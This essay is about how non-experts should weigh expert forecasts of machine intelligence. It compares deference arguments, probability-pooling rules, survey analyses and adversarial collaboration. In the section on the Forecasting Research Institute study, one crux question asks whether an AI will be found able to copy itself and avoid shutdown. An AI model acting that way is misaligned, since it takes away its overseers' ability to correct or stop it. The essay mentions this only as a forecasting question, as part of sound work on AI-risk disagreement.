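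Suppose a reader finds Landgrebe and Smith's book convincing and concludes that machine intelligence is impossible. Lewis would point out that few AI researchers agree with her. She could object that AI researchers want to succeed and know little about complex systems. But then she needs another group that knows more and shares her certainty, and Rapaport, who examined the same argument in detail, doesn't share it. Researchers are also so divided about when machine intelligence might arrive that Lewis's rule would leave her with little confidence in any particular year.

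### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that people should sometimes trust their own judgement over the experts', and that they can learn to tell when. (His target is broader than Lewis's position, as a reader of Lewis's essay noted on the forum LessWrong.) Yudkowsky's test is whether anyone who found the experts' mistake would gain by correcting it. An amateur shouldn't expect to beat the market price of a large company's shares, because thousands of professionals would get rich by finding an error in it. But no such reward exists for correcting a central bank. The Bank of Japan's officials were eminent, but they didn't lose their own money if they were wrong. Yudkowsky sided with a few economists who thought the bank was creating too little money, and he believes Japan's growth after it changed course in 2013 showed they were right.

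He also gives a humbler example. His wife suffered from winter depression, and the light boxes that doctors recommend didn't help her enough. He couldn't find any study that had tried far more light, so he put up more than a hundred bright bulbs in their home, which seemed to work. He didn't need to know more medicine than the doctors to try this, only to see that researchers had little incentive to run that experiment.

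Yudkowsky also thinks that the argument for modesty proves too much. Cranks believe that they have good arguments, so a modest person may conclude that her own confidence in an argument is no evidence that it is good. He replies that dreamers usually think they are awake, but people who are awake can still know that they are. Likewise, someone who can follow an argument has evidence that a crank lacks, even if both feel equally sure. And if everybody deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. Lewis accepts this last point and wants researchers to keep pursuing unpopular ideas, as long as they remember that those ideas are probably mistaken.

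By Yudkowsky's test, a survey of AI researchers deserves less deference than a share price. If their date for HLMI is twenty years too late, nobody can make money by correcting the survey, and no respondent will lose a job over it. Company leaders have money at stake, but they gain when investors believe them, possibly years before anyone learns whether they were right. A novice therefore has good reason to doubt that researchers have corrected all the obvious errors in the consensus.

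However, she can't infer from that whether the true date is earlier or later. Enthusiasts can say that academics have no incentive to notice how fast AI is improving, while sceptics can say that companies have no incentive to notice its limits. To improve on the experts, she needs a reason to distrust their estimate and a better estimate of her own, and most novices don't have a better estimate. Lewis's advice is better for them. Yudkowsky's test is still useful for deciding how firmly to hold an opinion borrowed from experts.

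### Deferring one question at a time

Lewis admits that his method gets difficult when it is unclear whom to ask. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. One had to know that the question was about atomic nuclei, not chemistry, to know that the physicists were the right people to ask. Likewise, anyone choosing between AI researchers, neuroscientists and professional forecasters has to judge some of the arguments before deciding whose opinions to average.

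He suggests a compromise in which a novice works out for herself what the answer depends on, then defers to specialists on each part. Astronomers and rocket engineers once agreed about how much acceleration space travel would need, but only the engineers knew whether a rocket could provide it. Similarly, the novice could ask complexity theorists about the Ingenia Theorem and engineers how many chips companies can make by 2035. This assumes she has listed the right parts. If she leaves one out, good answers to the others may mislead her.

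A further difficulty is that philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Elga defends the equal-weight view, but Kelly, who seems to be as good a philosopher, rejects it. Brian Weatherson argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that someone who holds the view and applies it to this dispute would have to become less confident in it.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts this objection and holds that people should revise their views in response to disagreement on most subjects, with an exception for their views on how to treat disagreement. Lewis makes the same exception and admits that it is inelegant.

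### Averaging needs a rule

Someone who decides to average the experts still has to choose how. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which AI Impacts uses. Another is the geometric mean of odds. For two experts, one multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. Forecasts of 1% and 10% correspond to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The square root of 99 × 9 is about 30, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

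| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0% and 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% and 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0% and 100% | 50% | Undefined |
| 0% from one expert, 50% from 99 others | 49.5% | 0% |

Suppose a civil servant's plan is worth funding only if the probability of machine intelligence is above 2%, and her two advisers put it at 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is about 5%, so she should fund the plan, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1%, so she should reject it. The results differ because lowering the smaller forecast from 1% to 0.1% hardly changes the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by two-thirds. She can't use the advisers' credentials to decide which rule to follow.

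Under the geometric rule, a single expert who says "impossible" also reduces the combined estimate to 0%, however many others disagree. Cromwell's rule would prevent this by forbidding estimates of 0%, but experts don't always follow it.

How to average two experts' probabilities depends on what one assumes about the experts. The arithmetic mean is right if one expert has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean of their odds makes more sense if both are measuring the same strength of evidence with some error, because it is the midpoint on the log-odds scale.

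The geometric mean of the experts' odds gives the same result whether a listener averages before or after new evidence is taken into account. Suppose two experts say 1% and 10%, and then a discovery multiplies the odds of machine intelligence by ten. With the arithmetic mean, the listener gets 37% if she averages first and then updates, but 31% if the experts update before she averages. With the geometric mean she gets 25% either way. Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* shows that Elga's equal-weight view has a similar problem with order.

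Sometimes every kind of average is wrong. Lewis repeats an example from the programmer Hal Finney, in which someone tosses two coins out of sight. One person learns that the first coin is heads, another learns that the second is heads, and each correctly says that there is a 50% chance of two heads. Anyone who hears both estimates and knows which coin each person was told about can work out that the chance is 100%, because a person who had learned of a tail would have said 0%. The same could happen with experts on machine intelligence. If machine intelligence requires both cheaper chips and a better learning method, a chip designer who knows that the chips will come and a programmer who knows that the method will come might each say 50%. A listener would have to ask for their reasons to discover that both requirements will be met.

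### Why the geometric rule failed on the survey

Adamczewski found that he couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds to the 2023 ESPAI data. For nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to researchers' answers had values that a computer could not distinguish from 0 or 1. One such value is enough to make the pooled answer 0% or 100%, and if both occur, the result is undefined. Part of the problem is that computers can represent a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Better software could fix that, but not the answers of exactly 0% or 100% that many researchers gave.

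He could have replaced extreme answers with milder ones, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%. But the choice of limit changes the result enormously, and the data give no reason to prefer 1% to 0.1%. He found that the arithmetic mean gave roughly the same results as the geometric rule with limits of 10% and 90%. He thought those limits extreme, because the survey had asked researchers for dates at those same probabilities.

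Averaging years instead of probabilities works even worse. When researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labour, their median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave extremely large numbers. Adamczewski chose the median, which gives the same curve whether taken across years or probabilities, though he says he has very low confidence that it improves on the arithmetic mean.

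### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

A listener can also ask experts what evidence would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's mind. Suppose a critic and a developer disagree about whether known methods are enough for machine intelligence. As a test, they agree to see whether, by 2030, a system built on a language model learns to drive in all conditions after about 20 hours of practice. The figures below are invented.

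| | Critic | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that known methods suffice | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that the system passes | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that known methods suffice if it passes | 46% | 90% |
| Chance that known methods suffice if it fails | 6% | 40% |

Each person's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates for a pass and a fail, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The critic's 10%, for example, equals (0.1 × 46%) + (0.9 × 6%). The two estimates are 60 percentage points apart today, and they will be 44 points apart if the system passes and 34 if it fails. A novice can follow this without understanding neural networks. She can also see when an expert's opinion would be the same whatever the result, which means the test has nothing to do with that expert's reasons.

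Opposing scientists sometimes go further and design and run decisive tests together, a practice that Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe as adversarial collaboration in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. It seldom ends with one side conceding. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried it reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had learned under what conditions each side's theory holds.

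The tests can also leave the central claims untested. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one such collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that experiments on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only peripheral parts of those theories. Similarly, LeCun, Landgrebe and Smith could all predict how well a robot will fold laundry, but Landgrebe and Smith's claim about complex systems might be consistent with any result.

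### An attempt on the risk from AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on the risk of catastrophe from AI, not on whether machine intelligence is feasible. The study took place just after the release of GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

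One project recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's opinion. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on the best 33.

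| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' estimates barely changed, and not all of the change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates changed so little. Pooling the final medians wouldn't have settled much, because the answer depends on the method used. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%.

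One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the species that died out after humans arrived. Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't knowingly disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, but these two groups apparently started from different ones.

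The two groups hardly disagreed about feasibility, however. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of mental work by 2100. That figure is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because the organisers chose participants for their opinions on risk, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. But the study does show that people can agree that machine intelligence is coming and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of its dangers.

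The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to find better cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, August 2024) tested a method in which experts draw diagrams of linked forecasting questions to show which answers would matter most. The institute has also checked short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. On 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress, so their records so far don't show which group to believe about the long term. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says questions due to be settled in 2030 may show whether good forecasters hold different views about long-term risks.

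### With limited time

Few people can spend 80 hours on the question, but they can do some of the following in much less.

| Time | What to do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Work out what probability would change the decision | One can estimate the costs and benefits |
| Minutes | Look up the median in a large survey, and how widely answers vary | Researchers know something about the date, and those who replied resemble those who didn't |
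| Minutes | Pool the forecasts by two rules and see whether the decision changes | Nobody means 0% or 100% literally |
| An hour | Ask what each side expects in the next few years that the other doesn't | Early results bear on the larger question |
| A day | Find the step on which two experts disagree, and ask a specialist about that | The step is narrow enough for a specialist to answer |

It also helps to keep two estimates, as Lewis recommends, one formed on one's own and one that takes other people's opinions into account. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. If she then reports 60%, someone who hears from both of them will count Adam's opinion twice. Experts should therefore report what they think on their own. A listener can ask them to do this, and she should act on her own second estimate unless she has good reason to think she judges the question better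 than the experts do.

The civil servant's threshold for funding her plan is 2%. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048. If her plan covers that period, she could give this forecast only a one-in-five chance of being right, treat the probability as zero otherwise, and still get 4%. That is above her threshold, so she can fund the plan without deciding who has the better arguments. If the plan cost ten times as much, her threshold would be 20%, and she would have to examine the arguments or find someone who could.
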